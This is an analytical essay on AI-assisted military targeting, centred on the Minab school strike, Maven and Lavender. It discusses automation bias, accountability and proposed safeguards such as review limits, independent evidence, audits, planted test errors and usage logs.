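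Three people familiar with the negotiations and documents told the Post that the American and Russian delegations, each with about ten lawyers, worked in closed session for about 15 hours. They said that the requirement for systems to be "predictable" and "reliable" also disappeared, along with a clause on ethical considerations. Public statements support the general account. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* says that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement, and that Washington and Moscow both favour national guidelines over binding international rules. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down" but adds that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

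Khlaaf and the American delegation in Geneva agree that approval by reflex involves little judgement, but a government can use this to oppose a requirement for human review as easily as a critic can use it to demand better review. Removing approval wouldn't necessarily make civilians safer, even if it often involves little judgement, because an approver who catches three errors in ten still prevents some mistaken strikes.

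In November the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called the agreement a significant achievement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before.

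### The call for a moratorium, and Britain's reasons for going ahead

The Geneva mandate concerns autonomous weapons, but states discussed military AI more broadly in separate informal UN exchanges in June 2026. Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for those exchanges. It also joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states had put safeguards in place, including reliable data, traceable systems, and limits on speed and scale that keep decisions within what users can mentally handle. The groups also want states to disclose immediately what role AI plays in their use of force.

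A moratorium would leave approvers with no AI recommendation to defer to. Its scope depends on how the word "basis" is read. It would clearly cover Lavender's lists if officers adopt them without looking at the underlying intelligence. It is less clear whether it would cover software that marks a truck in a video, which an analyst then confirms by eye. A broad ban could send staff back to conflicting spreadsheets and hand-kept databases like the one behind the Minab strike. The call for a moratorium is most persuasive for software that infers who belongs to an armed group, because approvers have little chance of checking those inferences.

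Governments that reject a pause cite military advantage and the safety of their own forces. Britain's defence readiness minister, Luke Pollard, told Parliament that autonomous weapons can help the armed forces do more, reduce risks to personnel and operate where an enemy contests access, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He promised "context-appropriate human involvement" and said people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions on the use of force. Britain had previously considered existing law sufficient but joined the consensus on preparing a new instrument.

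War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that Britain's defence investment plan gives more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, and that an agreement with Ukraine will let British forces train AI on battlefield data. At a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, the British army tried out ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system. Human Rights Watch says ASGARD's backers presented it as a way to cut targeting from hours or days to minutes and double the army's lethality.

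Like the American "appropriate", "context-appropriate" doesn't specify how long an officer should spend, what evidence to seek or when to refuse. Governments have a reason to be vague, since a check that suits a weapons depot would be useless against an incoming missile. But they could set different minimums for different kinds of target, and without any minimum it is hard to say that an approver has fallen short. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), from the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, an army can't learn how many mistaken targets its officers approve.

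### Who answers for a mistaken strike

Under a rule dating from the Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do in war. Individual guilt is harder to establish. The statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States hasn't joined, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians. An officer who sincerely believed that a school was a barracks hasn't committed that crime, even if he could easily have checked. An army can therefore breach its duty to verify targets without anyone being guilty of that crime, although it can still discipline people for negligence.

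The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a different kind of injustice. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of a complex automated system may similarly absorb the blame for an accident, despite having had little control over the system, and so protect the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The driver of the self-driving car and an officer with 20 seconds for each target are both in this position.

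Elish's argument doesn't excuse every operator. An officer who had an hour, a clear image and the authority to refuse, but approved the strike without looking, deserves blame. The argument applies to the extent that these conditions were missing, and it is a reason to examine the role of those who removed them, such as a commander who set a quota or an official who bought software without testing it.

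Nobody seems to have been blamed for the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi construction student. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from where al-Rawi was standing. His brother Anmar told Airwars that he had to identify the remains, and that the family needed two days to gather them.

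Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision to identify threats and that machine learning had helped find the targets of those strikes. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. In January 2025 it sent his family a letter of condolence that did not mention how he died or who would be held responsible. His brother said that the family received no compensation.

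Central Command based its denial that there was any indication of AI in this strike on an internal investigation. It later admitted that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. Both statements can be literally true if the investigators never looked for AI. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says those assessments haven't examined the technology used in choosing targets.

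Even if software found the car, the software may not have made a mistake. The car may have been a legitimate target and al-Rawi a bystander whom nobody saw. In that case, the failure would have been in the estimate of harm to civilians, and an accurate recommendation could have led to the same death. Or the car may have been the wrong one. His family can't find out which, and neither can an outside lawyer who wants to know whether the planners did everything feasible.

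The crumple zone therefore describes a risk that these cases don't yet confirm. No account of al-Rawi's death or the Minab strike names an approver whom the military has punished. An operator may still be blamed once the Minab report is public, but so far secrecy and missing records have protected operators as well as their superiors and suppliers.

UN investigators can reach findings on less proof than a criminal court needs. In its discussion of Minab, War on the Rocks quotes the standard used by the Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, which is "reasonable grounds" to believe something rather than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A mission can use this standard to conclude that a state broke the law without establishing which officer was at fault or what a particular program did. War on the Rocks also says that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the school, which goes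 further than the officials who told Bloomberg that staff had entered the site into Maven.

The duty to verify depends little on which account is right. If the planners could have looked at a current image or searched for the school, they had to do so, whether the false classification came from an algorithm or from an entry someone typed decades ago. The software's role matters more for deciding who else should answer for the deaths, including the people who maintained the database, told staff what Maven could do, or decided that a few days were enough for a thousand targets.

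## Ways to make human review more effective

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Armed forces can respond by improving the review so that approvers catch more errors, and by keeping unreliable software out of targeting so that fewer errors reach them.

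### The case for keeping the review

People also make deadly mistakes when they choose targets. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, spoke on the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* about three months after the war began. He said human biases worry him as much as deference to machines. In Maven's early days, he sometimes felt that people held machines to a higher standard than humans. He wants the military to use data instead of instinct to compare how well people, machines, and the two together perform.

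AI may also help an approver find reasons to refuse a strike. Shanahan suggested that software could flag when a public source such as Google Maps shows a school at a proposed target. In an October 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, Dan Summers proposed using AI as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic objections. He imagines an enemy commander whom an army could lawfully strike, but who is secretly discussing a ceasefire through an intermediary. A standard targeting file might not mention the talks. Software could alert the approver to them, but only if it had access to that secret.

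Summers argues that Western armies should redesign their oversight because its present form is incompatible with targeting at machine speed. He acknowledges that software can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning can use up the time it saves. He makes solving these problems a requirement of the new design, but presents no trial showing that anyone has solved them.

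There is little evidence that AI support has reduced civilian harm in practice. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) finds none and says the available evidence suggests the opposite. But the paper also calls it increasingly certain that Claude identified the Minab school as a target, which the officials' later accounts don't establish, so its reading of the evidence needs some caution.

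*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found that civilian harm rose in Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. It found no sign that AI had reduced the harm. The software may not have caused the rise, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed. But the finding counts against the claim that better detection leads to fewer civilian deaths.

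Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it.

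The case for AI-assisted review rests mostly on its potential. RUSI attributes the Minab strike to people who failed to keep the intelligence accurate, and it wants armies to keep testing both their models and the procedures around them.

### A limit on approvals

An army could set a minimum review time for each kind of target, which would limit how many targets an officer could approve. At 20 minutes each, an officer could approve at most 24 in an eight-hour shift. A commander who wanted 960 approved in that shift would need 40 officers or have to accept fewer targets. The minimum would apply only to approvals, so officers could still reject weak proposals quickly.

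Limiting how many recommendations each officer reviews gives them more time for each one. The limit also strengthens their authority to refuse, because an officer under pressure can point to a rule. Air traffic managers similarly hold aircraft on the ground when the controllers along the route can't safely handle more.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of such a limit in targeting, but commanders will probably push for more targets than staff can review. Shanahan said that in every American conflict, the demand for more targets begins after about two weeks of working through the prepared list. The software may also make it easy to approve targets quickly. Missy Ryan, the journalist who chaired the panel, compared the approval process shown publicly at a Palantir event to clicking through staff training, and another panellist counted four clicks.

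A limit doesn't ensure that officers use the time well, and it doesn't make a poor check, such as listening for a male voice, any more reliable. A commander could also get around the limit by assigning more officers with less training, and Shanahan suspects that Central Command already had too few targeting experts. Someone other than the commander who wants the strikes would therefore have to set the limit and decide when to lift it.

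### Compulsory independent evidence

Target vetting is optional under American doctrine. An army could make it compulsory and require at least one piece of independent evidence for every target, such as a new image that an analyst has interpreted without seeing the software's labels. If the evidence contradicted the target's entry, nobody could approve the strike until someone had resolved the discrepancy.

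The Minab case supports this rule, since a good current image or a search for the school might have exposed the error. The search may be more reliable, because a listing that names a school is hard to misread, while Shanahan suspects that newer pictures of the site didn't look very different from older ones.

The Pentagon's civilian harm teams did some of this work before Hegseth dismantled most of them. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials believe the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed in the year to March 2026 if the administration had kept it. Their view is informed, but it is a judgement about what would have happened, and some may have worked on the programme.

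An analyst could satisfy the rule on paper by attaching a second report that copies the first, so staff would have to trace each item back to the original observation. An enemy could also mark a missile depot as a school on a public map, so when a map conflicts with the target list, staff should re-examine the site rather than remove it automatically.

Some targets would never meet a requirement for a second source. A moving howitzer may leave before one is available, and no photograph can settle whether a man belongs to an armed group. An army could make an exception for targets that staff can watch live, such as the howitzer. An exception for suspected militants would be harder to justify, because those are the recommendations that approvers are least able to judge. The Israeli military reportedly required human sources to back up Lavender's predictions, which suggests that such a rule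 is workable, but the military relaxed it when the war began.

### Showing the age and origin of each source

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked on the same panel whether anyone approving the Minab strike had time to ask how old the information was. A screen could display this where reviewers would see it immediately. For the warehouse, it might show that an analyst classified the building from a photograph taken 12 years ago and that no one has recorded checking the building since.

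Such a display restores information and takes only seconds to read. There is no direct evidence that it would help approvers catch more errors, and explanations of an AI's advice had no significant effect on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Dates may help more, because an old date gives approvers a reason to doubt the recommendation, whereas an explanation supports it.

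The display must give the date somebody last observed the building. Staff reviewed the Minab school's entry several times without correcting it, so a "last reviewed" date would have made the old classification look current. Some databases may not contain the observation date, and a blank would then have to count as old.

Showing reviewers where each record came from has a similar problem. They would see that two reports were copied from one source, but not that separate, accurate records had the same innocent explanation, like the ones Christo's brother accounts for.

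If most targets carry a warning, officers will stop reading the warnings. An army could instead block approval of any fixed site that nobody has observed in the past, say, 30 days.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst could look at an image of the warehouse and write down what it shows before seeing the software's label or score. If the two answers differed, another person would investigate. This would make the analyst's judgement independent of the machine's. The "complete match" that the Israeli military describes for the Gospel would need that independence to be a serious check.

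Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that software wrongly labels 100 civilian buildings as military, and analysts working alone would make the same mistake with 20 of them. If the analysts record their judgement before seeing the label, only those 20 go forward without further investigation. If they see the label first and defer to it in 70 cases, at least 70 go forward this way. The West Point cadets recorded their own answer first and seldom followed wrong advice in the easier rounds, but the experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much the order helped.

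The procedure works only if analysts have evidence they can judge for themselves. Most would be guessing if they had to say from a man's phone records whether he is a militant. Analysts can also infer the software's answer from being asked about a building at all. To prevent this, the army would have to mix in sites that the software had dismissed, which adds to the work. If the analyst and the software both rely on the same outdated entry, they will agree, and the procedure will not catch the error.

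### Full review of the riskiest targets and random audits of the rest

When there isn't time to study every target, an army can fully review those where a mistake would be worst, using independent evidence, and audit a random sample of the others.

For a list of 1,000 targets, staff might fully review 100 and audit 90 of the other 900, chosen at random. If 45 of those 900 are wrong and staff recognise every error they check, they have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. On average they will find four or five, leaving about 40 on the list. The audit is therefore very good at showing that a list is bad, but it protects few people unless the army also stops striking from a list that fails.

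*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and report publicly even after grave harm to civilians. A rule tied to audits could stop strikes before anyone dies.

An audit is much less useful when errors are rare. If a school is the only mistake among the 900 targets, a sample of 90 has a one in ten chance of including it. The school might not be among the 100 targets chosen for full review either. Shanahan assumes that senior officers approved the Minab site very quickly, because it was on the standing target list and seemed to be an ordinary Revolutionary Guard facility. If an army ranks targets for review by their recorded function, it will repeat any mistake in the record. Ranking them by facts that don't depend on that function would be better, such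 as how close the nearest homes are or when somebody last looked at the site.

### Planted test errors

Airport security services test their screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording whether the screeners notice them. An army could test its approvers the same way, with false recommendations. It might present a known clinic as an ammunition store, then reveal the test once the approver has decided.

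Planting errors among the recommendations would give approvers who otherwise see only sound ones regular practice at finding bad ones. It would also let the army estimate the share of wrong recommendations that approvers let through, a figure missing from the whole debate. If an approver catches 35 out of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 70 percent, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 percent. Testing twenty approvers 50 times each would give a unit average accurate to within about three percentage points.

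The result of a planted-error test applies only to errors like those planted. Staff who invent the errors will probably think of clinics and schools but may overlook a borrowed phone. Approvers may also learn to recognise the tests. To avoid this, the army could use real recommendations that later proved wrong, starting with the Minab entry under a different name.

A false target planted to test the approver might reach a weapon, so the software would have to block it immediately after the approver's decision. An army that didn't trust the block could run the tests only in exercises. The catch rate would then probably be higher than in real operations, because approvers in an exercise aren't tired from a week of night shifts.

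### A record of when staff used AI

A log would show which software and version contributed to a recommendation, what data it used and what each person did with the result. Summers gives the example of Kabul, where investigators could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. If nobody can trace how software came to propose a target, the army can't learn from a mistake in the same way. Central Command couldn't say whether AI had helped select the strikes of February 2024, which even a basic log would have shown.

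A log that only investigators see restores none of the five conditions, because the approver can't use it when deciding. A label visible to the approver restores information, which the readers of the report on the Chinese ship lacked. Unless the software adds these labels automatically, they depend on staff admitting that they used AI. They will also mean little once nearly every document has one, so a useful label would describe what the AI did, such as translating a message or identifying the cargo.

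The log also has to include what happened after the strike. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, said on the panel that best practice is to have the damage assessed by a different unit from the one that carried out the strike. Otherwise, the people who chose the target help decide whether it was the right one, and the log will record too few mistakes to learn from.

### What changed after Minab

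Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command has added more public sources and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

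Using public sources and having staff recheck targets shortly before a strike are the more promising changes, because they address what went wrong at Minab. The missing facts there were publicly available, and a recently rechecked target is less likely to rest on a photograph from years ago. It is unclear how well the software's new check works. One person told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but the newspaper gives no number, and nobody has said how many wrong targets the check missed.

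Maven still can't correct the official target database by itself. If Maven flags a building today and a planner removes it from one list, the false entry stays in the database until a person changes it, and another planner may pick the same building next year. The flag would have had no more lasting effect than the analyst's note about Minab in 2019. Some defence officials privately say the chance of another Minab remains high, according to 72news.ru, which also relays Bloomberg's reporting.

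The check is meant to make it safe for staff to rely on Maven to warn them about stale intelligence, but it may also increase that reliance. Staff who already expected such warnings now have more reason to treat the absence of one as proof that a target is sound. Central Command could test how safe this is by running the software on old entries it knows are wrong and publishing the share that the software flags.

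More software also can't replace the staff who were cut. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) presents AI as the replacement for those staff. Maven can flag that a map shows a school, but it doesn't remove targets itself, so a person still needs the time to investigate the flag and the authority to act on it.

### When a second system helps

A second program improves a review if it uses different data and fails in different cases. Suppose two programs each mistake one civilian building in ten for a military one. Out of 1,000 civilian buildings, the first program mislabels 100. If the second fails independently, it will mislabel only about ten of those 100. But if 80 of the first program's mistakes come from outdated entries in a database that the second also uses, both will mislabel at least those 80.

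The chance that the first program and its checker make the same mistake is the first program's error rate multiplied by how often the checker fails in cases where the first program has failed. A supplier's advertised accuracy of 90 percent is a poor guide to how the checker performs in those cases, so the army has to test it on the first program's actual mistakes.

A program that compares this year's satellite images of the warehouse with last year's, or searches public listings, can find evidence that contradicts the old entry. A program that only reads the entry and writes a critical assessment of it adds almost nothing, however persuasive the assessment is. Two language models from different companies may not be independent checks, because they may have learned from much of the same text and will both read whatever file the army gives them. Summers's red team would have the same weakness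 if it worked only from the targeting file.

When the second system repeats the first one's error, the approver is worse off than with a single system, because agreement looks like confirmation. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures and build them into an institution, and names Minab as an example. A second system that reads the same records as the first would do this by making an old classification look verified.

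A good checker will also raise many false alarms. If one target in 1,000 is wrong and the checker flags 5 percent of the correct ones, staff will see about 50 false warnings for every true one. Unless someone has time to investigate every warning, staff will learn to dismiss them, probably including the true one.

### Keeping unreliable systems out of targeting

Under all of these remedies, wrong recommendations will still reach a person. Khlaaf's safety-engineering approach leads instead to testing a system before use and keeping it out of targeting if it fails. This is narrower than the moratorium Stop Killer Robots wants, because a system that passed could be used.

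The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires two senior reviews of any weapon that selects its own targets, one before design and another before deployment, Shanahan told the panel. An army could require the same reviews for software that proposes targets, which can currently fall outside the directive because an officer approves each strike. Shanahan wants a period of experiments before anyone uses the newest language models in combat. He said the companies themselves recommend independent evaluation to the Pentagon, but he isn't convinced it is happening.

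To show with 95 percent confidence that a system makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 recommendations, an army needs to test it on about 3,000 cases without a single mistake. A system that makes one mistake per 1,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of passing that test (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The cases must resemble the next war, and the army has to repeat the test after a major software update. It can collect enough cases for buildings by visiting sites or studying good images, but it seldom knows whether a suspected militant really is one, so it may never be able to show that software like Lavender is reliable enough. This supports the argument for excluding such software, because a human reviewer can't make up for the missing test.

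Testing the software alone would not have saved the school in Minab, because Maven could have passed a test on accurate records and then displayed the false entry. The army would also have to test its data, for example by comparing a sample of database entries with current images.

Exclusion is also hard to enforce. Summers observes that an army can ban a physical weapon much more easily than a judgement built into a process. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship's cargo put a false claim into circulation without using a targeting system. A ban would have to cover how staff use general-purpose tools, and commanders couldn't enforce it without a log of AI use.

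### The argument that an opponent will not wait

Defenders of faster adoption reply that rivals are building the same tools, and an army that spends years on testing may lose to one that doesn't. Summers thinks this logic is not necessarily wrong but incomplete, because restraint helps democracies keep their allies and the support of their own public. Küsters and Conradie are closer to the military's position. They want stronger human control, but consider it strategically defensible for Western states only if other states make commitments that outsiders can verify. Otherwise, the states that limit themselves put themselves at a disadvantage, and civilians elsewhere are no safer.

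Requiring adversaries to adopt the same safeguards is too strict a condition for quick checks. An American planner who spends ten minutes looking for a school loses very little if Russia doesn't do the same. That condition is more reasonable for a limit that would leave an army unable to hit missile launchers before they fire.

The war in Iran is a weak example of an opponent forcing a military to move faster. Shanahan said that Iran gave up the conventional fight from the start and relied on thousands of cheap drones which, as far as he can tell, had no AI. The United States also chose when to attack. Ukraine is under much more pressure, but its drone makers are wary of automation. Matviyuk, a developer there, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. The newspaper reports that his industry also considers the risk to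 civilians too high. A system that misses most of the enemy's vehicles gives an army little advantage, so testing can help the army as well as civilians.

An army that rejects exclusion would have to show what harm the delay would do. It could count how many targets from a past campaign would have moved or fired while staff carried out a particular check. The number would probably be high for mobile launchers and close to zero for factories. The army would also have to show that its people hit fewer wrong targets with the software than without it.

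Supporters of exclusion would have to show that removing a system leads to fewer mistaken strikes for the same military result. The system's errors alone don't show this, because staff would return to older methods that also produce errors. For example, people typed the false entry for the Minab school by hand. If the older methods produce a tenth as many targets, they may well kill fewer civilians even with a higher error rate. But that is an argument for a smaller campaign, which a commander could also run with the software.

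Only the armed forces have the records for these comparisons, such as how long each target spent under review and what each strike hit. A government that refuses exclusion because of the harm delay could cause could at least give the figures to legislators with security clearance.
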